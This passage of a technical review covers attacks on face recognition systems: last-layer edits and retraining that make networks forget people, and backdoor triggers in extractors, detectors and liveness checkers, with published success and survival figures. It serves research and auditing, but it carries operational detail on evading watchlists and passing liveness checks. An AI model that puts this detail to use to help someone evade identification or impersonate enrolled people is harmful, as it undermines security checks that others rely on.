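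Dumford and Scheirer found that 62% of the combinations failed to reach even the lower standard, although they limited the search to save time. They were confident that they could always find settings with a high success rate for any pair, but their results don't really support this. Zehavi and colleagues put the average success of the 2018 method at about 37%, compared with 94.82% for their own. The figures come from different networks and tests, so the size of the gap is unreliable, but there is little doubt that Zehavi and colleagues' method works better.

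Calculating a last-layer edit has other advantages for an attacker over the random search. It needs only photographs of its targets, while the random search needs thousands of test images of other people to check that the altered network still treats them normally. The random search also looks only for a network that accepts the impostor as the target, without requiring that it accept the target as the impostor. Finally, a last-layer edit can be mistaken for fine-tuning, but scattered changes in the first layer would look strange to anyone who compared the file with a trusted original.

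### Newer networks

Zehavi and colleagues reasonably chose FaceNet, which was very widely cited, because it had the best LFW score among published and peer-reviewed methods, but it is an old design. Öztürk and colleagues say that modern networks are typically trained on photographs of hundreds of thousands of people, with a required angular margin between one person and another. Such training ought to produce tighter and better separated cones, which might make it easier to remove one cleanly. That is only a guess from the geometry, and the best evidence on newer networks complicates it.

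Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) examined several leading pretrained systems in *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*. They found that face embeddings differ a good deal along some directions and hardly at all along the rest, so they lie close to a lower-dimensional space. They showed that this makes the last-layer edit less effective, both for hiding people and for merging them.

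A likely reason is that the edit depends on the network using many dimensions. After the edit removes a person's central direction, the remaining differences between that person's images must point in many unrelated directions for the images' similarities to stay near 0. If the network in practice uses only a fraction of its 512 dimensions, more of these differences will resemble each other by chance, and more pairs of images will still match.

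This gives operators only a little reassurance. Bowditch and colleagues call the effect a weak defence and propose a way for an attacker to overcome it. Nobody designed this protection into the networks, so an operator can't assume that the next version will have it. Their work does mean that nobody should apply FaceNet's 97% figure to another network without testing that network.

Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), in *WIP*, independently reused the edit to develop a way of detecting it. They created 2,000 altered models, some with one merged pair of people and others with four hidden people each. Their study shows that other researchers can use the edit, but it provides no evidence about newer designs because they also worked with FaceNet. They found that the outputs of a deep layer just before the edited one could separate pairs of the same person from pairs of different people with 99%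 accuracy. The edit doesn't change that layer, so an altered network still has the information it needs to recognise the hidden person and loses it only in the final step.

Two other recent studies, one by Öztürk and colleagues and the other *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion* (Zakharov, 2025), use a newer type of network and try to make chosen people unrecognisable through further training. Neither lists the last-layer edit among the methods it compares, so they do not settle the question.

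### Strict thresholds and large galleries

The tests on FaceNet also don't represent surveillance well. LFW has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so a network with a false match rate of one in 10,000 would be expected to make fewer than one false match in the whole test. That is too few to set a threshold for that rate. Zehavi and colleagues used the threshold that gave the highest overall accuracy, which treats a false match and a missed match as equally bad. On SLLFW, the unaltered network was wrong on about one pair in 20, which is too high an error rate for running a watchlist.

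A stricter threshold should make hiding more successful, and results from retrained networks suggest the same. After retraining with one of the methods that Öztürk and colleagues tested, a network still matched 33.0% of the targets' image pairs at a false match rate of one in 100, but only 12.8% at the stricter rate of one in 10,000. The retraining had not used these images. The unaltered network matched 98.5% and 91.2% of such pairs at the same two rates. Retraining changes a network differently from the last-layer edit, so these percentages don't apply to that edit, but a stricter threshold probably has a similar effect.

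The effect on everyone else is harder to predict, because one-to-one tests can miss serious damage to one-to-many searches. Another method in the same study scattered the embeddings of 1,000 people, and the network still matched 99.8% of other people's pairs in a one-to-one test. But in a search of a large gallery, it identified none of those other people at the strictest setting. People who weren't enrolled scored high against the scattered embeddings, which were still in the gallery, and this pushed the threshold too high for any true match to reach. Hiding one or ten people would presumably cause far less trouble than hiding 1,000, but Zehavi and colleagues did not run a gallery search, so their benign accuracy figures can't confirm this.

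They also did not measure where a hidden person would appear on an investigator's ranked list. If the similarity between her probe and her gallery photograph falls to 0, she should rank among the strangers, perhaps thousands of places down. But if the two images share a pose and lighting, their original similarity might be 0.79, which the edit would reduce to 0.3 with b² = 0.7. That is below *City Sentinel*'s threshold, so a live watchlist would not raise an alert, but it is high for a stranger and could put her near the top of a list that has no threshold.

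One experiment, using existing equipment, would answer most of these questions. Öztürk and colleagues trained their networks on 100,000 people, set their thresholds on a separate group, and searched a gallery that included 50,000 people who served only as distractors. Researchers could apply the last-layer edit to one of those networks, enrol the target in that gallery, and count the alerts at the strictest setting.

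## Retraining a model to forget a person

Further training can also make a network fail to recognise a chosen person, and most researchers who work on this want to protect privacy. Suppose a company trained its face recognition network on a woman's holiday photographs, and she asks the company to forget her. The company could delete the photographs and train the network again from scratch without them. The new network would have learned nothing from her pictures, but it would very probably still recognise her.

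### Why deleting the photographs isn't enough

A network trained for open-set recognition has to learn to tell any faces apart, including ones it has never seen. Leaving one woman out of a training set of 100,000 people hardly affects that ability. In the experiments by Öztürk and colleagues at the Idiap Research Institute in Switzerland, the unaltered network had never trained on any of the targets, yet it matched 91.2% of their image pairs.

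Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability*, tested deletion on a related task, recognising pedestrians by their whole bodies. They removed half of the 751 people in a training set and retrained the network from scratch, with only four images of each remaining person. In 90.3% of searches for a deleted person, the top result was still another image of that person. By contrast, an ordinary image classifier retrained without any pictures from one of its ten categories got none of that category's pictures right, because it no longer had a label for them.

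Researchers use the word "unlearning" for two different goals, which causes much of the confusion. The older one is to remove the influence of particular data. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, call retraining from scratch without the data the gold standard for this, and most methods try to imitate the result with less computation. A common check is a membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether a given picture was in the training data. A face network can pass that check and still recognise the person in the picture. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) makes a similar point about generative AI, that retraining without certain data doesn't stop a model from producing outputs that resemble them.

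The other goal, identity forgetting, is to make the network unable to link images of a chosen person. Deleting that person's data can't achieve this, so the developer has to deliberately damage the network's ability to recognise them.

### Pushing one person's photographs apart

Ordinary training pulls a person's embeddings together. In December 2025, Zakharov proposed a "dispersion loss" that does the reverse for the people to be forgotten. For two images of the same person, with embeddings xᵢ and xⱼ scaled to length 1, the loss is

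ℓ = max(0, m + xᵢ · xⱼ)

The product xᵢ · xⱼ is the cosine similarity, and m is a margin, which Zakharov set to 0.2. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over such pairs. A pair with a similarity of 0.6 has a loss of 0.8, and a pair at right angles has a loss of 0.2. The loss is zero at similarities of −0.2 or lower, so training stops pushing a pair apart before it distorts the whole space. In any number of dimensions, seven or more arrows can't all have similarities of −0.2 or lower with each other, so the loss can't reach zero for every pair if a person has seven or more photographs. A "hard" version of the loss counts only the most similar partner of each image, so training concentrates on the pairs that are still most alike.

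Zakharov retrained a modern network to forget ten people at a time, using only photographs of those people. For celebrities in the CelebA collection, this took about 15 images per person, with another 15 for testing. The average similarity between two test images of a forgotten person fell from 0.615 to 0.089, or to 0.086 with the hard version. For other people, it fell only from 0.616 to about 0.6.

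The retrieval tests used each held-out image as a probe to search a gallery that included the person's other test images and 75,000 images of strangers. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result shows the right person. Mean average precision also reflects how high the person's remaining images rank, and is 100% if they always rank above everyone else's. Zakharov measured the effect on other people with a separate search that matches frontal photographs to profiles.

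| People forgotten | Measure | Before | Dispersion | Hard dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Forgotten people, rank-1 | 98.2% | 57.4% | 56.3% |
| CelebA | Forgotten people, average precision | 88.4% | 13.0% | 11.5% |
| CelebA | Other people, rank-1 | 74.1% | 73.5% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | Other people, average precision | 70.1% | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| VGGFace2 | Forgotten people, rank-1 | 97.9% | 79.0% | 51.6% |
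| VGGFace2 | Forgotten people, average precision | 89.4% | 4.7% | 1.5% |
| VGGFace2 | Other people, rank-1 | 74.1% | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| VGGFace2 | Other people, average precision | 70.1% | 63.2% | 57.3% |

Average precision collapses, but in more than half of the searches the top result is still the right person. An investigator needs only one correct photograph with a name attached to identify someone. The VGGFace2 gallery held about 145 images of each forgotten person, and a search succeeds if any one of them comes first. Zakharov attributes the remaining matches partly to near-duplicate photographs and partly to how little aligned pictures of one face vary. A watchlist with a single passport photograph of the person would contain only one correct image to find, so these rank-1 figures probably understate how well the method would hide someone there. Some people were harder to forget than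 others, and the number of photographs didn't explain the difference.

Older unlearning methods did much worse, and an auditor could miss the failure. One retrains the network with random names attached to the forgotten people's photographs. Accuracy for those people on the usual classification test fell from 98.2% to zero, but rank-1 accuracy in the gallery search stayed at 98.2%, and the average similarity between their images didn't change. Chen and colleagues found much the same when they applied the method of Fang and colleagues to pedestrians. Average precision for the deleted people was 99.6%, compared with 99.9% before.

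### Why near-identical frames stay linked

Retraining, like the last-layer edit, does little to separate neighbouring frames of one video. Öztürk and colleagues explain this with a property called Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. If f(a) and f(b) are the embeddings of images a and b, then

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L ‖a − b‖

where L is a constant that depends on the weights. For embeddings of length 1, it follows that

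cos θ ≥ 1 − (L²/2) ‖a − b‖²

where θ is the angle between the embeddings. When the two images are nearly identical, the last term is tiny and the similarity has to stay close to 1.

Embeddings at right angles are about 1.41 apart. On the pixel scale that Öztürk and colleagues use, their example photographs from separate occasions differ by 115 to 136. L, the limit on how far apart two embeddings can be per unit of pixel difference, must be at least 0.012 for photographs that differ by 120 to have embeddings at right angles. For two frames that differ by only 10, L must be at least 0.14, about twelve times as large. A network that sensitive would probably also react badly to small changes in everyone else's photographs.

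They therefore treated images that differed by less than 30 as taken on the same occasion and kept only one of them. If the near-duplicates had stayed in, the loss on those pairs could never have fallen, and the constant push to separate them would have destabilised training.

### One direction for each photograph

Öztürk and colleagues (September 2026) divided the people in WebFace4M, a large collection of face photographs, into groups. The retain group is the 100,000 people used to train the original network. The forget group is 1,000 people, or 5,000 in a larger test, whom the network should no longer recognise. The test group is 1,000 people who were neither used in training nor targeted for forgetting, so it shows what happens to the general public. They used 80% of each forgotten person's photographs for the retraining and held back the rest to check whether the network had forgotten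 the person or only certain pictures.

They proposed three new losses, each combined with ordinary training on the 100,000 retained people:

- Centroid push moves each image away from the average direction of that person's images. It is cheaper than comparing every pair, but the average keeps shifting as the images move.
- Extended CosFace treats every photograph of a forgotten person as a different person. It adds a reference arrow for each photograph to the temporary last layer used in training, and the normal training process then spreads the photographs out as it would spread out strangers.
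- The orthonormal frame chooses a fixed target direction U for each photograph in advance, almost at right angles to all the others and to the retained people. The loss is 1 − f(x) · U, which is zero when the photograph x lands exactly on its target.

The methods that only push images apart tend to leave a wide spread of scores. Many scores fall below the threshold but are still higher than those of two strangers. Öztürk and colleagues call this weak forgetting. In strong forgetting, the scores look just like those of strangers. The difference matters most for investigators' ranked lists, because they have no threshold.

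### Forgetting and its price

The table gives results for the convolutional network iResNet-34 after it forgot 1,000 people. Unless a column gives another rate, the threshold allows one false match in 10,000 comparisons or, for the gallery search, one false alert in 10,000 searches for people who aren't enrolled. "Other people" are the test group. Their one-to-one figures start higher because Öztürk and colleagues compared each probe with an average of several photographs, so it is best to compare figures within a column.

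| Method | Forgotten people, photos used in retraining | Forgotten people, new photos | New photos at 1 in 100 | Other people, one-to-one | Other people, gallery search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 74.4% |
| Dispersion | 16.5% | 21.6% | 43.1% | 97.8% | 62.2% |
| Hard dispersion | 9.7% | 12.8% | 33.0% | 98.0% | 64.9% |
| Centroid push | 42.3% | 48.5% | 66.6% | 97.9% | 0.0% |
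| Extended CosFace | 0.1% | 23.2% | 54.8% | 98.2% | 68.3% |
| Orthonormal frame | 0.0% | 10.6% | 38.0% | 95.2% | 55.3% |

The orthonormal frame almost completely hides the photographs it trained on. Even at the looser threshold of one in 100, the network matches only 0.2% of pairs of these photographs. But it matches 38.0% of pairs of new photographs, which is worse than hard dispersion. A person who handed over her old pictures would have much less protection if an agency compared two pictures taken afterwards. She would be better protected if it compared a new picture with an old one, since the network matched only 0.5% of such pairs at the strict threshold.

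One-to-one accuracy again understates how much the retraining worsens recognition of everyone else. At the looser threshold, every method in the table still matched at least 99.5% of the other people's comparisons, but the orthonormal frame cut the share found in the gallery search from 74.4% to 55.3%. A city that used such a network would miss many more of the people it was looking for, including people the network was never meant to forget.

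That loss of accuracy on other people nearly disappeared on newer designs. Öztürk and colleagues repeated the strict tests on two vision transformers, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B. With the orthonormal frame, ViT-B matched 9.6% of pairs of new photographs of forgotten people. It found 69.9% of other people in the gallery search, against 70.2% before the retraining. On ViT-S, the share found in the search fell from 70.1% to 67.1%. Hard dispersion hid people better on ViT-B, with 5.5% of new pairs still matching, but cut the share of other people found to 59.7%. A buyer who checked only average accuracy would almost certainly not notice the orthonormal frame on ViT-B.

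The number of forgotten people matters too. After iResNet-34 was retrained to forget 5,000 people, the search found only 29.5% of the test group with the orthonormal frame method and 58.0% with hard dispersion. The study did not test forgetting only one person. That would presumably reduce recognition less, and Zakharov's runs with ten people suggest the same, but the two studies used different networks and tests.

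Two unlearning methods failed. NegGrad+, which trains the network to mislabel the forgotten people, left 82.9% of new pairs matching. *CURE* (2025), designed to erase people from face networks without needing names for the photographs, reduced matches for forgotten people, but the network then found only 14.5% of the test group in the gallery search. Öztürk and colleagues gave every method the same amount of training instead of using its published settings, so *CURE* might do better with its own settings.

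Forgetting can also introduce a new error, in which the system mistakes one forgotten person for another. Dispersion pushes forgotten people's images into parts of the space where they overlap. At a threshold meant to allow one false match in 10,000, images of two different forgotten people matched 3.6% of the time with plain dispersion, 1.2% with hard dispersion and 26.5% with centroid push. These figures are for the photographs used in retraining, and new photographs gave lower rates. Extended CosFace and the orthonormal frame avoided this problem.

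### What an old database can undo

An agency that already holds 20 photographs under one name can average their embeddings into one template, even if the network no longer links the photographs to each other. Averaging largely cancels the directions peculiar to each photograph and keeps whatever they still share. If every pair of photographs has a similarity of only 0.1, the template has a similarity of 0.26 to a new photograph of the same person.

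Öztürk and colleagues measured this at a false match rate of one in 1,000. With extended CosFace, 12% of new images matched when compared with single photographs, and 95% matched when compared with the average. With the orthonormal frame, the share rose from 1% to 27%. They conclude that an operator also has to delete old linked templates.

The effect is weaker in a strict search. The gallery in their identification tests used averaged templates, yet at one false alert in 10,000 searches, the search found only 5.4% of the people forgotten with extended CosFace. An averaged template would therefore help a passport gate or an investigator with a suspect in mind far more than a live watchlist.

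### Whether forgetting is the opposite of a backdoor

Öztürk and colleagues call identity forgetting "the opposite" of a backdoor because a backdoor makes a system accept a comparison it should reject, while forgetting makes it reject a comparison it would otherwise accept. They add that in forgetting, it is the defender who changes the model.

*A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker show their own face and pass as any enrolled person. Retraining a model to forget someone does not make this kind of impersonation possible.

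It is wrong about backdoors in general, because the last-layer edit that Zehavi and colleagues published in 2023 is a backdoor that causes missed matches. Weak forgetting has the same two requirements as that edit. The two papers also give similar examples. Zehavi and colleagues list an "anonymity attack" on airport cameras and an "unlinkability attack" on street cameras, while Öztürk and colleagues want to stop an image from surveillance footage from matching the photograph in the person's identity document. Öztürk and colleagues don't mention the 2023 work in their review of backdoors.

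An engineer who retrains a network to forget someone at a citizen's request and an engineer who does it for a bribe could produce identical files. Calling the first engineer a defender describes that person's authority and doesn't distinguish the two models. The useful differences are whether someone with the right to decide approved the change, whether the people who rely on the model know about it, and what it was for. A tester can't determine any of these from the weights, so an operator needs records of who asked for each change and who approved it.

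Retraining a model to forget someone also doesn't require a large company's resources. Zakharov used one graphics processor and photographs of only the people to be forgotten, so somebody with just the model file and pictures of a friend could do the same. This method is slower than the last-layer edit and changes weights throughout the network, so comparing the model with a trusted original would reveal more changes. Öztürk and colleagues retrained on photographs of all 100,000 retained people, an approach that suits the original developer.

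An attacker can use a request to forget data to activate a backdoor. The survey *How Secure is Forgetting?* (2025) describes this attack on kinds of model other than face recognition. The attacker plants a backdoor along with data that keep it dormant, then asks the operator to delete those data.

### Privacy for whom

The privacy argument for forgetting is strong. People can't change their faces as they would a password. A network can recognise them even if they never agreed to appear in its training data, and deleting their photographs doesn't prevent this.

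Instead of retraining the model, an operator could block the person in its database. Clearview AI, which runs a face database that police search, does this for people in Illinois under a legal settlement. According to the law firm Edelson's *Illinois Residents*, a resident uploads a photograph, and Clearview uses it to find the person's other pictures and block them from search results. Retraining has a wider effect because it applies to every gallery searched with the altered network.

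The forgetting applies only to the retrained network. A police force that switches to another supplier can recognise the person again, and so can the same supplier's next version if the supplier trains it from scratch without repeating the forgetting. Forgetting also affects uses the person may want. A passport gate running the altered network would reject her passport, and a search for her as a missing person would probably fail.

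The main objection to this method is that a supplier could use it to secretly exempt favoured people, such as a minister's relatives or an officer's criminal contacts. Outsiders already struggle to check simpler promises. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog argued that only a government investigation could establish whether Clearview blocks Californians who opt out. Checking whether a model had been retrained to forget someone would be harder, because a tester would need to know whose photographs to try.

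Disclosure would answer much of this objection, but publishing the names would defeat the purpose for some people, such as those hiding from a violent partner. A supplier could publish how many people a version forgets and give their names to an independent body, which could compare that version with the original and check that it forgets nobody else. That would work only if the supplier wanted the changes to be easy to verify. Öztürk and colleagues treat detectability as a drawback, and call the person who detects the alteration an "adversary". That makes sense for a citizen who fears being singled out as someone with something to hide, but a police force needs to know whom its network can't recognise, so it would benefit from changes that are easy to detect.

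## Failures set off by what the camera sees, and faults before recognition

Retraining a network to forget a woman affects every photograph of her, but a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, would let her choose when to go unrecognised. She could wear the glasses on the street and take them off at passport control. Whoever altered the network doesn't need to know in advance who will wear them, so one alteration can work for many people.

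The trigger has to reach the extractor in good enough condition to work, and a bad camera angle, the alignment step or a liveness check can prevent that. An attacker could also alter the detector or the liveness checker rather than the extractor.

### How a network learns a trigger

Suppose a company trains a closed-set classifier to recognise its 200 employees. Somebody adds training pictures of many different employees, all wearing the same glasses and labelled "chief executive". The faces differ, so only the glasses predict the label, and the network learns to rely on them. In ordinary photographs the face still predicts the name, so benign accuracy hardly changes. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, describe how too many altered pictures make the network worse at recognising ordinary ones, while too few make the trigger unreliable.

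The same kind of poisoning works on an open-set extractor. Training pulls all images with one name towards one reference arrow. If pictures of many people with the same visible feature share a name, the network learns to map any face with that feature to one region of the embedding space. It still does this after the developer removes the temporary last layer, including for people who were never in the training data. Le Roux and colleagues found that networks typically learned to match triggered faces faster than to match real people, probably because a fixed pattern is simpler than a face.

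That region has no name attached to it once the system is in use. So in the main attack Le Roux and colleagues tested, an accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone who wears it afterwards matches the accomplice's entry. This could get an intruder through an office door, but it is of little use against a watchlist, because police fill watchlists with mugshots and passport photographs, in which wanted people rarely get to choose what they wear.

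An accomplice can sometimes achieve the same thing with a clean network. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes FIBA, an attack in which the accomplice enrols wearing a pattern, and any attacker wearing the same pattern can then get past the system. Its success rate peaked at 100%. FIBA uses an adversarial example rather than a backdoor, so an inspector who searched the network's weights for tampering would find none.

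### Glasses, make-up, smiles and lamps

Glasses, the trigger in the poisoned face classifier of 2017, are cheap and unremarkable. But if any visible trigger is common, strangers set off the fault by accident and benign accuracy falls, while a guard may notice a rare one.

Make-up is harder than glasses to remove at a checkpoint. *MakeupAttack* (2024) used software to transfer make-up styles onto photographs, and claims to be the first attempt to use configurable styles as triggers. It notes that many strong backdoor attacks are weaker on faces, because people easily notice small changes to a face and an inspector may spot the poisoned pictures. The method also tries to limit how much poisoning reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Results on edited photographs probably overstate how well real make-up would work, because a person can't apply a style as consistently as software can.

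Sarkar and colleagues used facial expressions as triggers. Some came from a phone app that makes a face look older, younger or happier, and others were real expressions, such as a smile or arched eyebrows. They thought expressions suited automated passport gates because an immigration officer can't confiscate them. They report that the triggers did not interfere with ordinary performance, but in their passport gate scenario the normal training pictures showed expressionless faces. This is reasonable for a gate, where most people look blankly at the camera, but on a shopping street every smiling passer-by would set off the fault. An operator would soon notice if the fault gave them all the same wrong name, but might blame poor footage if it only caused missed matches.

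*Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems* (2020) proposed light as a trigger. Light leaves nothing on the person for a guard to find, but the camera has to pick it up despite daylight and street lamps, and it may fall on bystanders.

We can't use published success rates to rank these triggers, because the studies used different networks and most work of this period used fixed lists of names. Their practical differences are easier to judge. Glasses are probably the most realistic choice for someone walking past a street camera, since they keep their shape and look the same from day to day.

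### What happens when the trigger isn't quite right

Early experiments mostly tested a network with exactly the trigger it had been trained on, in the same place and at the same size. *Trembling triggers* (Pasquini and Böhme, 2020) examines what happens when the trigger moves or changes. The network tested was a classifier for 2,622 people that another team had backdoored, with a square pattern as the trigger. The backdoored classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures was about 75%, 3 percentage points below the clean version's.

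With the exact trigger pattern, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen name 89% of the time. Moving the pattern or covering part of it lowered this success rate the most. Shrinking it lowered the rate much more than enlarging it did, and some parts of the pattern mattered more than others. Changes in sharpness made almost no difference. A few changes raised the rate, such as increasing the contrast or moving the pattern towards the centre of the picture. No change too small for a person to see brought the rate below 50%.

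When the trigger failed, the classifier nearly always gave the correct name. A person relying on a trigger to avoid recognition may therefore be identified if a scarf half covers it.

Eight volunteers then held printed copies of the pattern next to their faces in front of a webcam. The success rates were similar to those for patterns added by software, although the network was generally less confident and the size of the difference varied from person to person. This is good evidence that a printed trigger can work when a cooperative person lines it up with a frame on a screen, but somebody walking past a street camera would have no frame to guide them.

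Pasquini and Böhme also tested a network that estimates age. With the trigger, the poisoned network gave the attacker's chosen answer a little under 85% of the time, but it also did so at least 40% of the time without any trigger. The clean version had been right only about 55% of the time, and after the poisoning almost all the network's mistakes were the attacker's answer. A success rate therefore means little unless the researchers also report how often the same error occurs without the trigger.

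### Why early methods failed on strangers

Voth and colleagues took closed-set classifiers with working backdoors and tested the networks as open-set systems. They used four face recognition systems and several triggers, including sunglasses and a hat.

The backdoored networks missed too many ordinary matches for any buyer to accept, and the trigger often failed. In one test, FaceNet was trained to distinguish 100 people, with a hat as the trigger. At a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000, it missed 44.6% of ordinary same-person pairs in the LFW test, and the hat failed to produce the false identity 71.6% of the time. With ArcFace, a newer system trained with an angular margin between people, the hat failed 26.4% of the time, but the network still missed 41.0% of ordinary pairs.

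The threshold had a large effect. On the same FaceNet network, the hat failed only 1.3% of the time when the threshold allowed one false match in ten. An experimenter who used a threshold that loose would have reported a nearly perfect backdoor.

The number of people in the training set seems to explain much of the damage. When Voth and colleagues trained ArcFace to distinguish only five people, it missed 97.9% of ordinary pairs at the one-in-1,000 threshold. A network can tell five people apart using a few crude differences, and it loses much of its general ability to recognise faces as it learns to do so.

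Their solution was a new loss function, Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. One of them had developed an earlier version in a bachelor's thesis, Dane (2023), *Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*. It explains that one part of the loss keeps the network's behaviour normal when the trigger is absent, and the other teaches it the false identity when the trigger is present. The thesis reports that the method is highly effective on open-set systems. But the attacker must control the training process, so the method suits a dishonest training contractor rather than somebody who can only slip pictures into a dataset.

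Le Roux and colleagues later showed that the special loss isn't necessary. They poisoned a dataset of thousands of people and kept the ordinary training method. All five types of extractor they tried learned to match different people who wore the same trigger, with success rates at or near 100%. Most also kept their ordinary accuracy. The two results are compatible if the early methods failed mainly because they retrained the network on so few people. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but it fits the improvement that Voth and colleagues saw as they added more people.

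Small patches rarely worked as triggers when the attacker left the correct names on the poisoned pictures. Attempts without an accomplice to make someone wearing a trigger match many enrolled people succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

### Faults in the steps before recognition

An extractor can only work with the picture it receives, so if the detector misses a face, the extractor has nothing to compare. If the detector finds the face but misplaces the eyes and mouth, the alignment step turns the face the wrong way, and even an untampered extractor receives a tilted or distorted crop. A detector can also report a face where there is only a printed pattern. A liveness checker can mistake a photograph for a living person, or the reverse.

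Le Roux and colleagues altered some detectors to report a face wherever a pattern appeared, and others to misplace the landmarks on real faces that carried a trigger. Tested alone, the altered detectors did so up to 99.3% and 99.6% of the time, respectively. They still found ordinary faces about as well as clean detectors did, so a standard detection test would not have exposed them.

The altered liveness checkers accepted between 99.9% and 100% of fake faces that carried a trigger, and their error rates on ordinary images stayed close to those of the clean versions. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (Iwamatsu, 2025) also studies attacks on this step. A backdoored liveness checker would not help a fugitive evade street cameras that have no liveness check.

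### What survives a whole system

A 99% success rate on one component doesn't say what the complete system will do. Le Roux and colleagues made their 20 systems from two detectors, two liveness checkers and five extractors, and altered at most one network at a time in the 15 attack scenarios. Their test pictures showed 256 people. They summarised each result as a survival rate:

survival = D × L × E

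D measures how reliably the detector finds the triggered faces, L is the share of those that the liveness checker accepts, and E is the share of the remaining pairs of different people that the extractor matches. In one system, an attack that misplaced the landmarks scored 97.4% × 97.6% × 98.3%, or 93.4%. With the other liveness checker, the same attack scored 97.4% × 1.6% × 55.2%, or 0.9%.

The table compares these two systems, which use the same types of detector (MobileNetV1) and extractor (MobileFaceNet) and differ only in the liveness checker. "Success alone" is the result for the altered network by itself.

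| Network altered | Trigger | Success alone | Survival with AENet | Survival with MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | Pattern across the face | 92.4% | 93.4% | 0.9% |
| Detector, misplaced landmarks | Small patch | 99.3% | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| Detector, invented face | Wave pattern | 92.8% | 71.8% | 73.5% |
| Detector, invented face | Bordered patch | 99.0% | 32.5% | 1.9% |
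| Liveness checker | Pattern across the face | 100% | 82.5% | 79.9% |
| Liveness checker | Glasses | 100% | 52.5% | 40.3% |
| Liveness checker | Small patch | 99.9–100% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Liveness checker | Patch optimised for the network | 100% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Extractor | Pattern across the face | 100% | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Extractor | Small patch | 100% | 19.8% | 20.8% |
| None (FIBA) | Wearable pattern | – | 23.6% | 26.0% |

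An attack that works on one component in isolation may fail in a full system. The optimised patch fooled both liveness checkers every time in isolation but almost never survived the full system. Le Roux and colleagues think alignment probably damaged it. The attack that misplaced landmarks with a pattern across the face scored between 82% and 94% in all ten systems that used AENet, but about 1% in those that used MobileNetV2. A buyer therefore can't judge a detector's risk without knowing which liveness checker comes after it.

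The attack moved the landmarks about ten times as far from their proper positions as an ordinary detector's errors would, so the extractor received distorted faces unlike any in its training data. The attack worked because the extractor often gave similar embeddings to two different people's faces when both were badly distorted in the same way. Nobody had altered the extractor, and testing it with properly aligned faces would have found nothing wrong.

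The 52.5% survival rate for glasses reflects an ordinary weakness of the extractor as well as the backdoor in the liveness checker. Altering that checker can't by itself make two people look alike. The glasses covered the eyes in every picture, which must have made the clean extractor produce similar features for different people. It matched 62.5% of the pairs that reached it. With IRSE50, the most accurate extractor in the study, the match rate fell to 23.8% and survival to 20.0%.

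Loose thresholds probably made this worse. With the small patch meant only for the liveness checker, the clean MobileFaceNet still matched 2.9% of pairs of different people, and another clean extractor, RobFaceNet, matched 11.5%, both far above the usual reference point of 0.1%. At a strict threshold, the altered extractors would probably keep most of their success, because they had learned to bring triggered faces close together, but the results for glasses and distorted faces on clean extractors might fall a good deal.

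The survival rate also counts the liveness check only once, although both the accomplice and the intruder have to pass it. This is reasonable if the accomplice can keep trying until enrolment succeeds. If each person gets only one attempt, the rate for the small patch on an altered extractor falls from 19.8% to about 4%.

For street surveillance, the more important adjustment is to leave the liveness check out of the calculation, because street systems often don't have one. Much of the protection in the table comes from the liveness checkers, which stopped about four fifths of the faces with that small patch even though they belonged to living people. Without a liveness check, as in *City Sentinel*, only the detector and extractor count, and the product rises to 99.0% × 97.8%, or about 97%.

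Le Roux and colleagues also tried adding a network that rejects poor-quality pictures before the liveness check. Survival of the pattern across the face fell from 71.3% to 29.8%, but survival of the small patch on an altered extractor rose from 19.8% to 51.3%. The extra filter can't explain that rise, because it can only remove pictures, yet about 54% passed both checks, up from 20.5% when the liveness check was the only one. Something else must have differed between the two tests, so they are weak evidence on whether a quality check helps.

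Despite these problems, the conclusion that one altered network can compromise a whole system still holds for impersonation. The most reliable triggers, however, were patterns that software laid across the whole face. Someone submitting a digital photograph could use one, but wearing one past a camera would be much harder.

### In front of a real camera

The same researchers printed some of their triggers and tried them with a webcam. The pattern that makes a detector invent a face had a survival rate above 95% when the accomplice and the intruder used the same printout. The trigger for misplaced landmarks was less stable, with the landmarks flickering between the right and wrong positions, and the researchers didn't calculate a survival rate for it.

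They also trained an extractor to respond to an ordinary sticky note held in the hand. The attack succeeded every time in digital tests. They then photographed ten people over two days. The attack worked through the whole system for about 70% of pairs when both pictures came from the same day, but for only about 20% when they came from different days. Le Roux and colleagues blame the drop on changes in conditions such as lighting. Drawing on the note or covering several of its sides with a hand could also stop the attack from working.

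The 20% figure is the more useful one for most real systems, since people usually enrol on one day and use the system on another. It is only a rough estimate because it comes from ten people and one type of trigger. Still, the drop from 100% to 70% to 20% for the same trigger shows that a digital success rate is a poor predictor of what will happen at a gate.

### Whether a trigger hides the person wearing it

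Le Roux and colleagues tested only impersonation, not evasion, so their survival rates don't measure how often a wanted person with a trigger would fail to match their own photograph on a watchlist. A person whom the system mistakes for an accomplice could still match their own photograph.

Suppose two wanted men wear the same trigger, and an altered extractor gives them the embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The first number comes from the trigger and the others from their faces. The embeddings have a similarity of 0.64, so at a threshold of 0.35 the system treats the men as one person and the impersonation works. The first man's watchlist photograph, taken without the trigger, has the embedding (0, 1, 0). Its similarity to his new image is 0.6, also above the threshold, so the system still sends an alert.

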